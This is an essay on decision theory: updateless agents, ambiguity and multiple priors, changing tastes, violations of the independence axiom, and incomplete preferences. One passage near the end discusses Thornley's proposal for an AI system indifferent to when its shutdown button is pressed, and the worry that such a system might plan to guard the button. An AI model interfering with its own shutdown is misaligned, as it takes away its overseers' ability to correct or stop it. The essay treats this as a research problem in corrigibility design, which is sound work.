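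Siniscalchi gives a short argument showing how the two conditions restore the sure-thing principle. Suppose an agent will choose between betting on amber and betting on blue if it hears that a ball is not green, and will receive some amount *x* if the ball is green. Consequentialism implies that its choice after hearing "not green" cannot depend on *x*. Dynamic consistency implies that it ranked the two plans the same way beforehand, so that earlier ranking cannot have depended on *x* either, even though the ball might still have been green then. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2023) note in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that if both conditions hold for every way of dividing up the possibilities, the sure-thing principle holds in general.

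This argument does not apply to an updateless agent, because such an agent rejects consequentialism. Once the coin has landed heads, the only remaining choice is between losing $100 and losing nothing. If the agent faced that choice on its own, it would keep its $100. After the coin flip, it pays Omega because of what would have happened on tails, so it treats the subtree differently from the same choice on its own.

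Its defenders might answer that it does this only where Omega connects the branches. In Hammond's trees, every path ends in a fixed outcome and every chance event has a fixed probability, so nothing that happens on tails can depend on what the agent would have done on heads. An updateless agent with one prior meets all of Hammond's conditions in such trees, but it does so because it already uses one prior to add up its branches. To show that it *should* use one prior this way, its defenders need a reason to ignore unrealised branches in ordinary problems that isn't also a reason to ignore them in the mugging. Hammond's own reason applies in both cases. He calls his condition on subtrees almost tautological, because an agent that has reached a certain point really faces only what lies ahead, and someone who refuses to pay Omega would say the same. One could hold that another branch matters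 only when someone in it responds to the agent's policy. That position is coherent, but it needs an extra premise that doesn't follow from the theorems.

Hammond allows for agents that care about their earlier resolutions by counting whether they kept a resolution as part of the outcome. An updateless agent could likewise treat losing $100 to Omega as a different outcome from simply losing $100. But Hammond admits that if one may keep adding details to the outcomes, the requirement to judge acts by their consequences becomes a tautology. An agent with many priors could defend its choices in the same way, so redescribing outcomes gives no advantage to an agent with a single prior.

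### An urn of unknown composition

In economics, an agent faces ambiguity when it knows too little to settle on one probability distribution. The standard example, from Daniel Ellsberg, is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins a prize whatever it does. If not, the agent learns only that the ball is not yellow, and then bets on red or black for the same prize.

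Suppose the agent has one prior for each possible number of black balls, *b*, from 0 to 60. It ranks each option by the lowest chance of winning that any of these priors gives it. This is the maxmin rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized in 1989. When the news arrives, the agent conditions each prior separately.

| Bet | Chance of winning, judged beforehand | Worst case | Chance of winning after "not yellow" | Worst case |
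|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (90 − *b*)/90 | 1/3 | 30/(30 + *b*) | 1/3 |
| Black | 60/90 | 2/3 | *b*/(30 + *b*) | 0 |

Before the news, the agent prefers the plan to bet on black because it wins if the ball is black or yellow, and there are exactly 60 such balls, however many there are of each. After the news, yellow balls can no longer make up for a shortage of black ones, so the agent prefers to bet on red. Its preferences have reversed even though it updated every prior correctly.

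A sophisticated agent foresees the reversal. In a version of the problem that Siniscalchi analyses, it can instead take a safe ticket beforehand. The ticket pays half the prize if the ball is red or black and the whole prize if it is yellow, so it is worth at least half the prize under every prior. Betting on black would be worth two thirds of the prize, but the agent knows that it would switch to red, which is worth only a third, so it takes the ticket.

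An updateless agent with the same set of priors bets on black, because it chose that policy at the start and has no reason to reconsider. But it needs to remember what yellow would have paid. If yellow had paid nothing, a bet on red would have been worth at least 1/3 beforehand and a bet on black possibly 0, so the agent would have chosen red. It therefore bets differently in the two versions, even though after hearing "not yellow" it faces the same two bets with the same evidence. An agent with a single prior never needs to know what yellow would have paid, because it bets on black if it expects more than 30 black balls and on red if it expects fewer.

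Someone who accepts consequentialism will find the dependence on yellow absurd. An updateless agent can hardly object, since it also has to know what tails would have paid before deciding what to do on heads.

The agent with many priors also does not want to rewrite itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's theorem about agents that choose a whole policy at once depends only on the assumption that two policies with the same effective behaviour are equally good. If two such policies are equally good under every prior in a set, they have the same worst case, so the proof also applies to this agent. Self-endorsement therefore does not require a single prior. The agent endorses itself because it chooses its whole policy by one fixed standard, and the lowest value over a set of priors is as fixed a standard as an average.

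### Avoiding the reversal while still updating

Economists have mostly wanted to keep some form of updating, because models are much easier to solve when each decision depends only on the present situation. They have looked for ways to let an agent with many priors update without reversing its plans.

An agent with multiple priors can be consistent over time if its set of priors is restricted. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, prove a close parallel to the Bayesian result. An agent that uses the maxmin rule and judges each situation only by what can still happen is dynamically consistent if and only if it conditions every prior separately and its set of priors is *rectangular*. A set is rectangular if it contains every prior formed by combining one member's probabilities for the possible news with other members' probabilities conditional on each piece of news.

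The urn's set of priors is not rectangular. Its priors give "not yellow" a probability between 1/3 and 1, and they give red a probability between 1/3 and 1 once the ball is known not to be yellow. The two probabilities are linked because both depend on *b*. Making the set rectangular breaks this link and adds a prior on which all 90 balls are red, even though the agent knows that only 30 are. Under this prior, the bet on black never wins. The worst case for the bet on red is still 1/3, so the agent now prefers red both before and after the news.

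Epstein and Schneider work through a similar urn with a narrower range of compositions and acknowledge that consistency reverses the ranking most people find natural. The set of priors must also fit the news the agent expects. If the agent were going to learn whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular, and the agent could keep preferring black. So the agent has to use different sets of priors about the same urn depending on what it expects to learn.

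They answer that the set represents the agent's preferences, which also reflect its reasoning about its later choices, rather than a list of the urns it thinks possible. They think the restriction is natural in many other cases, for instance when a quantity goes up or down by one at each step and the agent knows only that the chance of a rise lies within some interval. The agent can then form its beliefs one step at a time, and any beliefs formed this way generate a rectangular set.

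This solution doesn't extend easily to other models of ambiguity. In the smooth ambiguity model, an agent assigns a probability to each prior and dislikes variation in expected utility across priors. Savochkin and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, such an agent can satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism in only three cases. Either there is no ambiguity about which news will arrive, or no ambiguity remains after it arrives, or the agent's ambiguity aversion has a special exponential form and its beliefs meet a condition that resembles rectangularity.

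Another approach keeps the original set of priors but changes how the agent updates it, so that the agent's plan remains the best one. In 2007, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff worked out such rules, in which the agent conditions only some of its priors. In the urn, the agent could discard just the priors with fewer than 15 black balls. After "not yellow", the lowest probability of black is then 15/45, the same as the lowest probability of red, so the agent has no reason to abandon black. If yellow had paid nothing, the plan would have been red and the agent could have kept every prior. Under these rules, the agent's beliefs about the urn therefore depend on the payoffs as well as the evidence. An updateless agent reaches the same bets more directly, by keeping its beliefs unchanged and following its plan.

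Epstein and Schneider describe a related approach by the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who adapted engineering methods for controlling a system whose workings are uncertain. Under Hansen and Sargent's updating rule, the agent still prefers the plan it chose, but its rankings of other plans may change.

If the agent would have had choices to make in branches that did not occur, its best choice now can also depend on what it would have chosen there. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, gives an example in which the probabilities are known but the agent puts extra value on certainty. A fair coin lands heads, and the agent can take $40 for sure or an even chance of $100. On tails, it would have had the same choice. By the formula Wakker uses, taking the $40 on both sides scores 25.7, gambling on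 both sides scores 24.2, and taking the $40 on one side and gambling on the other scores 23.9. So the agent should make the same choice on heads that it would have made on tails.

Now suppose that on heads the agent could also choose an even chance of $112. The best plan is to take that gamble on heads and the $100 gamble on tails, which scores 26.0. Wakker asks how the agent on heads should rank the two options it passed over. If it holds its plan for tails fixed, it prefers the $100 gamble to the $40. If it considers what it would do without the $112 gamble, its plan for tails changes too, and it prefers the $40. Wakker defends the second method, because otherwise the ranking of two options depends on whether a third is available. He grants that some readers may take the result as a reason to reject resolute choice altogether.

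He also describes an example by the economist Mark Machina that makes such dependence look less strange. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about who gets it, but thinks it fairer to toss a coin than to choose. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother preferred a coin toss to giving Abigail the treat, so by her own preferences she should toss again. She gives the treat to Abigail anyway, because it matters to her that Benjamin had a chance of winning, even though that chance is now gone.

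As Wakker notes, the practical drawback is that an agent's present decision may depend on everything that might have happened to it but didn't. Machina suggested that the agent could ignore distant possibilities whose influence has faded. An ordinary updateless agent has this drawback whenever its branches affect one another, but an agent with many priors may also have it in problems like the urn, where the branches don't affect one another.

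Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, thinks there was never a conflict to resolve. A plan covers the situations the agent expects it might face, and he argues that economists have applied dynamic consistency to decision trees the agent may not have had in mind. His example is an investor who doesn't know what a drug company will disclose about its trials. In the urn example, the agent may similarly hear "yellow", "not yellow" or nothing. It still prefers black if it hears nothing, but prefers red if it hears "not yellow". Hill considers it enough that the agent's initial preference for black agrees with its preference in one of the situations it planned for.

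This kind of agreement is weaker than self-endorsement. Suppose the agent keeps the urn's full set of priors but thinks there is an even chance that it will hear nothing, whichever ball is drawn. Betting on black in every case wins with probability 2/3. If all 60 balls are black, switching to red on hearing "not yellow" wins with probability only 1/2. So the agent would still like to bind itself. Hill's condition allows this because it compares bets that stay the same whatever the agent hears. Hill also proves that if the agent expects to hear exactly "yellow" or "not yellow", consistency requires a rectangular set, so in the original problem the agent has to give up its preference for black.

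An agent can keep both dynamic consistency and consequentialism with a set of priors if it doesn't have to rank every pair of options. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) discusses agents that prefer one option to another only when all their priors agree. For these agents, satisfying both conditions corresponds to conditioning each prior separately. In the urn example, red is the better bet under priors that put the number of black balls below 30, and black is better under those that put it above 30. The agent therefore has no preference between the bets before or after the news, so no preference is reversed. But this also means that its preferences don't determine which bet to make.

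### Refusing free information

In 2009, the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued that treating choices like Ellsberg's as rational means accepting absurd behaviour elsewhere. Agents who make such choices may let irrelevant sunk costs influence them or refuse free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also complained that the "beliefs" in these models are hardly beliefs in the usual sense, since there is no good account of how to update them. In their simpler explanation of Ellsberg's results, people learn to distrust bets whose odds someone else may have manipulated, which is sensible in ordinary life, and misapply this caution to an honest experiment.

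The urn example shows how an agent can come to refuse information. If the agent bets at once, without hearing whether the ball is yellow, it bets on black and wins with probability 2/3. If it waits to hear, it expects to bet on red when the ball is not yellow, and its chance of winning may be only 1/3. It therefore prefers to bet without the information.

Siniscalchi replies that the agent refuses the information to limit what it can do later, as Ulysses does by having himself tied to the mast, and not because it objects to the information itself. Hill instead concludes, from his own way of calculating the value of information, that an agent refuses information only when accepting it would spoil other information it expected to get, so the refused information isn't free.

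An updateless agent has a better reply than either. Whether it has one prior or many, it has no reason to refuse information unless others treat it differently for having received it. It can learn that the ball is not yellow and still bet on black.

The sunk-cost objection is harder to answer, because an updateless agent does let lost possibilities affect its choice. But anyone who uses this objection to argue for a single prior must also explain why the agent should pay Omega. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation of Ellsberg's results is a stronger objection to having many priors. If caution about unknown odds is only a misapplied habit, an agent with many priors may be consistent and still have no good reason to base its choices on the worst case.

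### Policies that no other policy dominates

A better argument for a single prior compares whole policies, as an updateless agent does, and doesn't rely on consequentialism. It requires only that the agent not choose a *dominated* policy, meaning one that does worse than some alternative in at least one world and better in none.

Abraham Wald proved the first results of this kind, called complete class theorems, in the 1940s. In a simple version, there are finitely many possible worlds, and the agent cannot influence which one is real. It can choose one of finitely many policies or pick among them at random with any odds. In each world, the utility of a random choice is the average of the policies' utilities, weighted by those odds. If a policy is undominated, there are positive weights on the worlds, adding up to one, under which no other policy has a higher expected utility. Conversely,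 any policy that is best under positive weights is undominated.

With two worlds, a graph shows why. Each policy is a point, with its payoff in one world on the horizontal axis and its payoff in the other on the vertical. Because the agent can randomise, the achievable points form a solid shape without dents. An undominated point lies on the upper right edge, and one can draw a downward-sloping line through it with the whole shape on or below the line. The slope of the line gives the ratio of the two weights.

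Randomising is essential here. Suppose three policies have payoffs of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) in two worlds. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but the third isn't best under any weights. Tossing a coin between the first two gives expected payoffs of (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4).

The theorem is a serious objection to an agent that applies the worst-case rule to each decision separately. Suppose the agent makes two decisions whose payoffs add up, and each option is written as its payoffs in two possible worlds. The first choice is between (2, 2) and (20, 1), and the second is between (2, 2) and (1, 20). The worst-case rule picks (2, 2) both times, for a total of (4, 4), while the other two options would have given (21, 21). No single prior could lead to both cautious choices, because the first requires a weight of at most 1/19 on the first world and the second requires at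 least 18/19. An agent that uses a single prior for both decisions cannot make this mistake, as long as its weights are all positive.

But the agent can also avoid the mistake by applying the worst-case rule to its whole policy. The four combinations are worth (4, 4), (22, 3), (3, 22) and (21, 21), and the last has the best worst case. So the example supports choosing a whole policy at once, but it gives an agent that already does this no reason to discard its other priors.

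The argument is also limited in the ordinary counterfactual mugging, where neither policy dominates because paying is worse on heads and better on tails. Someone who refuses acts as if heads had a probability above 10/11. Dominance settles the question only in a symmetrical version, in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and gives $1,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent that pays on both sides gains $900 either way. An agent that treats its answer on the other side as already settled considers only the $100 cost, refuses each time, and ends up with nothing.

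### A prior that follows from the policy

The theorem guarantees that an undominated policy maximizes expected utility under some prior, but the agent may not have used that prior to choose it. Suppose three policies have payoffs of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6) in two possible worlds. If the first world has weight *w*, their expected utilities are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 6, so the third policy is best for every *w* from 0.4 to 0.6.

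An agent might choose the option that yields 6 in both worlds because it assigns the worlds equal probability and calculates expected values of 5, 5 and 6 for the three options. Another agent might have no opinion about which world is likelier and choose the same option because it prefers a worst case of 6 to a worst case of 0. We can attribute the prior *w* = 0.5 to both agents, but only the first used it to choose. For the second, *w* = 0.5 is just one of many priors that we could infer from its choice.

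The difference shows when the second agent faces another problem, with payoffs (10, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 3). The worst-case rule again selects the third policy, which is best only when *w* is between 0.25 and 0.3. The agent's apparent prior has therefore changed, although the agent has learned nothing about which world is real. If it expects both problems and chooses one policy for the pair, it does best to take (0, 10) in the first and (10, 0) in the second, for a total of (10, 10). Each of those choices is best in its own problem for any *w* from 0.3 to 0.4.

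The theorem holds as stated for each of these policies. But the weights depend on which problems the agent expects to face, and an agent's opinion about which world is real shouldn't depend on that. The weights describe the trade-offs in the agent's policy and may not correspond to any belief.

A commenter called Anthony made a similar point under Vasco Grilo's 2026 summary of Hammond's original paper, *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*. Anthony distinguished showing how an agent's behaviour can be represented from showing how the agent should compare its options when it makes a decision. Hammond's theorem derives a ranking from existing behaviour, and the complete class theorem likewise starts with a policy.

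If every undominated policy fits some prior, an agent loses nothing in behaviour by adopting one and calculating with it. Defenders of a single prior can reply that only behaviour matters, but that doesn't tell the agent which prior to adopt. Every set of positive weights leads to an undominated policy, including weights that no sensible person would take as beliefs. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2012), in *Rationality of belief*, make this complaint about defining rational belief as having a prior over every possible source of uncertainty. They argue that the definition is too weak in some respects, because it doesn't separate rational beliefs from irrational ones, and too strong in others. They add that the Bayesian approach, applied on this scale, cannot describe how anyone forms a prior.

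The earlier reasons for keeping the prior fixed apply most directly to an agent that uses its prior to choose. The worst-case agent has a reason to protect its policy and the rule it used to choose that policy, but it has no weights of its own to protect. Any prior that fits the policy would describe it equally well.

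## Does consistency over time require a single fixed utility function?

An agent can be consistent over time without choosing by a single prior, as long as it picks its whole policy by some fixed rule. The argument for updatelessness also assumes a fixed utility function. That assumption looks safer than the single prior, since an agent whose goals change could easily come into conflict with itself.

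### Tastes that change with the date

A hyperbolic discounter might divide each payment by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On day 0 it compares $100 on day 10 with $150 on day 11. The first is worth 100/11, or 9.1, and the second 150/12, or 12.5, so it prefers to wait for the $150. On day 10 the $100 is worth 100 and the $150 only 75, so it takes the $100. Its preference reverses even though it has learned nothing new, unlike in the mugging, where the agent's preference reverses because of something it learns.

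On day 0 this agent would pay up to $3.40 to lock in the later payment, and on day 10 it would pay up to $25 to undo the lock. A naive agent that can do both pays twice and gets the $100 it could have had without paying.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, attributes reversals of earlier plans to how the agent weights different dates. Someone who values champagne on 26 September only because it is her birthday gives that date the same weight all year, but if she values it more as the day approaches, the weight changes daily. Strotz proves that when weights depend on distance from the present, the agent will keep confirming its earlier plans only if it discounts exponentially.

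The agent can therefore end its conflict by discounting each payment according to its calendar date instead of its distance from today. For example, it could always divide a payment by one plus the number of days from day 0 to the payment. On day 10, the $100 and $150 would still score 9.1 and 12.5, so it would wait for the $150. An updateless agent with day 0's utility function would do the same. An agent that fixed its weights on day 10 would be just as consistent, but it would take the $100.

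Strotz asks which of a person's selves over time should have authority over her spending. He finds this hard to answer because "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He compares her to a family of brothers in which, each year, the oldest divides the income of an estate and then dies. The present head of the family has a motive to set up a trust that his successors can't revoke. He can bind them because he comes first, but it's hard to see why that would make his wishes count for more than theirs.

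The usual responses to changing tastes are the naive and sophisticated ones, which Hammond (1976) also considered in *Changing tastes and coherent dynamic choice*. Neither gives the first self any authority over the later one. The naive agent switches on day 10, while the sophisticated agent foresees the switch and looks for a way to prevent it. According to Schwarz, in *Aggregating utility across time*, the agent should make the first choice by the preferences it has then, and treat its later self as it would treat a different agent. This guides the first self's choice but puts the later self under no obligation.

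Strotz's one practical suggestion is to trust a person to decide now how to divide her spending over the rest of her life, starting a couple of years from now. In the example, this favours day 0 over day 10, because on day 0 both payments are still some way off. But the reason to trust the earlier self is its distance from the temptation, and that isn't always enough. A seven-year-old is far from every decision of her working life, and few people would let her make those decisions in advance.

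We could instead add both selves' values together. Adding day 0's values to day 10's gives 109.1 for the $100 and 87.5 for the $150. But if we first multiply day 0's values by 11, so that both selves value the $100 at 100, the totals are 200 and 212.5, and the $150 has the higher total. Strotz points out that comparing utilities between the selves of one person raises the same difficulty as comparing them between people. Either total would give the agent a fixed utility function, so we can't choose between them on grounds of consistency.

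Behaviour can also fit a fixed utility function while the agent's tastes are changing. Selden and Wei, in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which naive and sophisticated agents follow the same path and some unchanging utility function represents it. Suppose an agent has 33 loaves to eat over three days. Its satisfaction each day is the logarithm of the number of loaves it eats, and it gives today, tomorrow and the day after weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. It plans to eat 18, 9 and 6. On the second day it has 15 loaves left and new weights of 1 and 1/2, so it eats 10 and leaves 5. A sophisticated agent also eats 18, 10 and 5, and so would an agent with permanent weights of 18, 10 and 5 on the three days. The sophisticated agent's tastes would therefore look stable to an observer, although on the first day it would have given something up to bind itself to 18, 9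 and 6.

### The mother's coin

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) gives the opposite example, a mother whose tastes never change but don't fit a utility function over who gets a treat. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she prefers tossing a coin to either.

The mother's preferences violate the independence axiom, because mixing both options with the same third one changes how she compares them. If we mix "Abigail gets it" and "Benjamin gets it" half-and-half with "Abigail gets it", the first mixture still gives Abigail the treat for certain, and the second is the coin toss. The mother is indifferent between the original options but prefers the coin toss. Expected utility can't reproduce this, because the average of two equal utilities is never higher than both.

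Suppose the mother scores a policy by multiplying Abigail's chance of the treat by Benjamin's. Giving it to either child outright scores 0, and a coin toss scores 1/4. If Abigail wins the toss and the mother then considers only what can still happen, handing over the treat scores 0 and tossing again scores 1/4, so she tosses again, and she will have the same reason to do so after the next toss. If she instead scores her whole policy, tossing again whenever Abigail wins the first toss gives Abigail a 1/4 chance and Benjamin a 3/4 chance. That scores 3/16, which is less than the 1/4 for letting the first toss stand.

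So she hands over the treat and has no reason to precommit or modify herself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's theorem about choosing a whole policy also applies to her, because two policies with the same effective behaviour give the children the same chances.

Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences*, quote Machina's answer to the charge that people who deny that one can value each branch by itself are inconsistent. Machina answers that the charge assumes consequentialism, which applies to choices over time the very assumption these people reject. Gul and Lantto find this quite compelling. An updateless agent should too, because it gives the same answer when someone calls it inconsistent for paying Omega.

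In an answer to the question *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, Scott Garrabrant writes that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that an agent stops caring about worlds where it observed something different. Updateless agents still care about those worlds, so he thinks the discovery of updatelessness should have led people to abandon utility theory. In his work on geometric rationality, he drops the independence axiom and ranks options by multiplying expected utilities instead of adding them, as the standard theory does.

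He illustrates this with a married couple who are deciding where to live. Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California, and they will go there if he gets it. Otherwise they must choose between Atlanta and Boston. Say their utilities are as follows:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 5 | 10 |

If California had never come up, the products would be 6 for Atlanta and 10 for Boston, so they would choose Boston. With California possible, planning on Atlanta as the fallback gives Alice an expected utility of 2.8 and Bob 8.2, for a product of about 23. Planning on Boston gives them 2 and 9, for a product of 18. They choose Atlanta as the fallback because Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants. If the job then falls through, they still go to Atlanta, so nobody can charge them a penny to switch to Boston.

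Garrabrant's examples support the claim that an agent which chooses a whole policy can drop the independence axiom without coming into conflict with itself. If his conclusion means that updatelessness and expected utility are incompatible, it is too strong, because an ordinary updateless agent maximises expected utility over policies and is stable.

The mother could also satisfy the axiom if getting the treat after a fair toss counted as a different outcome from simply getting it. Hammond admitted that such redescriptions can turn his own requirement into a tautology. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that argues for abandoning expected utility, makes the same objection to this defence of the axiom. Requiring a single utility function rules out very little if the function can depend on anything the agent cares about, including what might have happened.

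The essay also discusses a more modest defence by Academian, a LessWrong writer. He takes indifference between the children to mean only that the mother has no preference strong enough to sacrifice any chance of something that matters more. She may like the toss, but she wouldn't accept even a tiny extra risk to a child's life for it. The essay replies that other violations are large. In its example, the decision to gamble on one branch depends on whether another branch holds ten million euros or five. But the ten million can't protect the gambler from a loss, because the gambler receives it only if the gamble never takes place. The mother's reason is better, because Benjamin really did have a chance.

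*On The Independence Axiom* first claimed that sophisticated planners who violate independence also escape exploitation, but later accepted a correction from Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety. Such a planner may pay for something it could have kept for free, because it cannot trust its later self. The mother and the couple avoid this only because they stick to their policies.

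Whether they are entitled to do so is still disputed. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility by showing how an agent that violates it can lose money, and it includes a chapter against resolute choice. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) had already argued that if an agent values a prospect for its own sake, as the mother values a fair chance, then its behaviour over time doesn't show that it is irrational. A defender of updatelessness can't easily side with Gustafsson, because anyone who uses an argument against resolute choice to conclude that the mother should toss again must explain why the same argument doesn't imply that the agent should refuse Omega.

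### Preferences with gaps

The mother can compare any two policies, but many people can't compare every pair of options. Let A be a seaside holiday with $50 of spending money, A− the same holiday with $40, and B a holiday in the mountains. Someone may prefer A to A− and have no preference between B and either of them. This lack of preference isn't indifference, because someone indifferent between B and each of the seaside holidays would also have to be indifferent between A and A−. Bales, Cohen and Handfield note in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that such gaps are ubiquitous in ordinary life, although standard treatments count them as irrational.

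The case against gaps is that they can lead to a loss. She starts with A. Someone offers her B in exchange, and since she doesn't prefer A, she may accept. Then someone offers her A− for B, and she may accept that too. If she makes both trades, she ends up with the holiday she started with and $10 less.

Her preferences permitted these trades without requiring them, so a rule for choosing among permitted options can prevent the loss. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes that an agent never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, she must refuse A− and keep B, even though she still has no preference between the two. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops a similar rule for whole plans, in which the agent looks ahead and rejects any plan that is strictly worse than another it could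 have followed. This rules out making both trades. Petersen proves that agents using this rule avoid such losses. For sophisticated agents, the proof also covers problems where the probability of an event depends on what the agent would do afterwards, as in transparent Newcomb.

Under Thornley's rule, someone who began with B may take A−, but someone who gave up A may not, even though both are choosing between the same two holidays. The rule therefore violates consequentialism, the requirement that a choice depend only on what can still happen. An updateless agent has no grounds to object, because it violates this requirement too.

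Thornley's simple rule isn't enough when chance is involved. Let (3, 0) be an outcome worth 3 by one of an agent's standards and 0 by another, and suppose the agent prefers one option to another only if both standards agree. It prefers a coin toss between (3, 0) and (0, 3), worth 1.5 on average by each standard, to a certain (1, 1). But once the coin lands, it has no preference between the outcome it got and (1, 1), so it may swap whichever way the coin lands. If it would swap in both cases, it is certain to end up with (1, 1), which it likes less than the toss. The simple rule doesn't forbid the swap, because (1, 1) is no worse than anything the agent turned down. A policy of swapping after only one of the two results would be acceptable, so whether the agent may swap now depends on what it would have done had the coin landed the other way.

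The example also illustrates a problem with incomplete preferences that Lederman (2023) identifies in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. The agent prefers the toss to (1, 1), but it prefers neither of the toss's results to (1, 1). This violates the seemingly obvious principle that if one lottery is better than another, some possible result of the first must be better than some possible result of the second. Lederman shows that this principle conflicts with the independence axiom when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options.

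### Acting as if the gaps were filled

The most direct argument that gaps are unstable comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*. Wentworth had once argued that an agent with incomplete preferences need not follow a dominated strategy, but he changed his mind. He and Lorell model such an agent as a committee whose members must all approve any trade. John and David are choosing a pizza:

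| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John's utility | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David's utility | 1 | 3 | 2 |

John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and that they are then offered anchovy for mushroom or pepperoni for anchovy. If they use their vetoes, John's expected utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If they agree beforehand to give up both vetoes, John's rises to 2 and David's to 2.5. The agreement completes their joint ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. In less convenient cases, they can choose at random which vetoes to give up, with odds that leave the chance of anchovy unchanged and shift some of the chance of mushroom to pepperoni.

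One of the weak points Wentworth and Lorell list in their own argument is that John and David think only of the pizza in front of them when they trade, yet think ahead when they make their agreement. A committee that chose a whole policy would rule out using both vetoes, because accepting both trades is better for both members. It could also give up only John's veto, which yields 1 for John and 3 for David, or only David's, which yields 2.5 and 1.5. None of these three remaining policies dominates another, so the committee can pick any of them without first deciding how much each member counts.

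In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that this only moves the problem to the start. Once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replies that one can't infer a preference from a single choice, because an agent that takes B over A once may take A the next time. His essay describes a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it might as easily have set off towards the water.

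Wentworth is right about behaviour within one policy, because the complete class theorem applies to John and David just as it does to possible worlds. If the agent can randomise, any undominated policy is best under some positive weights on the utilities of the agent's members. For example, accepting both trades is best when John's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3. If the agent chooses a single policy to cover every problem it will ever face, all its behaviour will fit one complete utility function.

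But the agent need not have used that function to choose. Petersen points out that no other sequence of actions would predictably leave the agent better off by its own standards, so it has no reason to replace its incomplete preferences with it. Thornley also separates the claim that rational agents must satisfy an axiom from the claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. An argument about how an agent will appear to an observer bears on the second claim more than the first.

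The distinction matters in practice because Thornley wants to use gaps to design an AI system that lets people switch it off. If the system has no preference about when people press its shutdown button, it has no reason to spend resources on influencing when they press it. Wentworth says that for this purpose he cares about what the system does, and that a plan to guard the button is no better if it was one of several permissible plans. Petersen agrees that permissibility isn't enough, and relies on other parts of Thornley's proposal to keep the system from interfering.

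Petersen also considers whether repeated choices gradually close the gaps when the agent meets options it never foresaw. For problems without chance events, he proves that repeated choices close no gaps if the set of final outcomes stays the same. If new outcomes appear, some gaps can close, but the agent can still choose among outcomes that are incomparable with one another and that nothing else beats. A further result guarantees at least one such outcome for each group of comparable options, assuming that if X is comparable to Y and Y to Z, then X is comparable to Z. This assumption is demanding, because someone who prefers each of two holidays to staying at home may still be unable to compare the holidays with each other.

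### Values that refer to the agent

Wei Dai raises a different problem for a fixed utility function in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Indexical values refer to the agent's own position, with words such as "me", "here" or "now". Dai says that they are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent that has them may want to change them when it thinks about itself. Updateless decision theory avoids the problem because the form of its utility function assumes that the agent has no such values.

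For example, suppose a machine will make two copies of a selfish agent tonight and put them in rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 has a button that gives its occupant $100 and takes $300 from the occupant of room 2. Before the copying, the agent regards both copies equally as its future self, so it values a policy of pressing at ½ × $100 − ½ × $300 = −$100. Tomorrow the copy in room 1 will want money for itself and will gain $100 by pressing, so the agent would like to bind that copy tonight not to press.

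The copy in room 1 has learned nothing about what the world contains, since the agent already knew there would be one copy in each room, and only the meaning of "me" has changed. The utility function in Dai's theory takes a complete history of the world as input, and a history doesn't specify which person in it is the agent. The function could be based on the total money of both copies, or on the money of whoever is in room 1, and either version would stay the same overnight. But no function of the history alone can express "money for me".

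The agent that discounts by distance has the same problem with "now", because "ten days from now", unlike "26 September", refers to a different date each day.

Dai thinks that people seem to have indexical values, and he leaves open what they should do about them. If they exchanged those values for stable ones before a conflict arose, they would still have to choose which stable values to adopt. The selfish agent, for example, could adopt equal concern for both copies or concern only for the copy in room 1, and either would be stable. Tonight it would choose equal concern because of what "me" happens to mean tonight, but its later copy has no obvious reason to respect that meaning.

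### Belief or concern

Giving a world more weight has the same effect on an agent's choices as scaling up the utility there. If the agent can care more about a dollar in one world than in another, its choices therefore reveal only the product of probability and utility. Consider two agents that Omega might ask for $100:

| | Probability of heads | Probability of tails | Value of a dollar on heads | Value of a dollar on tails |
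|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second agent | 10/11 | 1/11 | 1 | 10 |

The second agent is nearly sure of heads but cares ten times as much about money if the coin lands tails. For both agents, multiplying belief by concern gives heads and tails equal weight, so they rank every policy the same way and both pay. Petersen compares trying to infer someone's preferences from a choice to having one equation with two unknowns.

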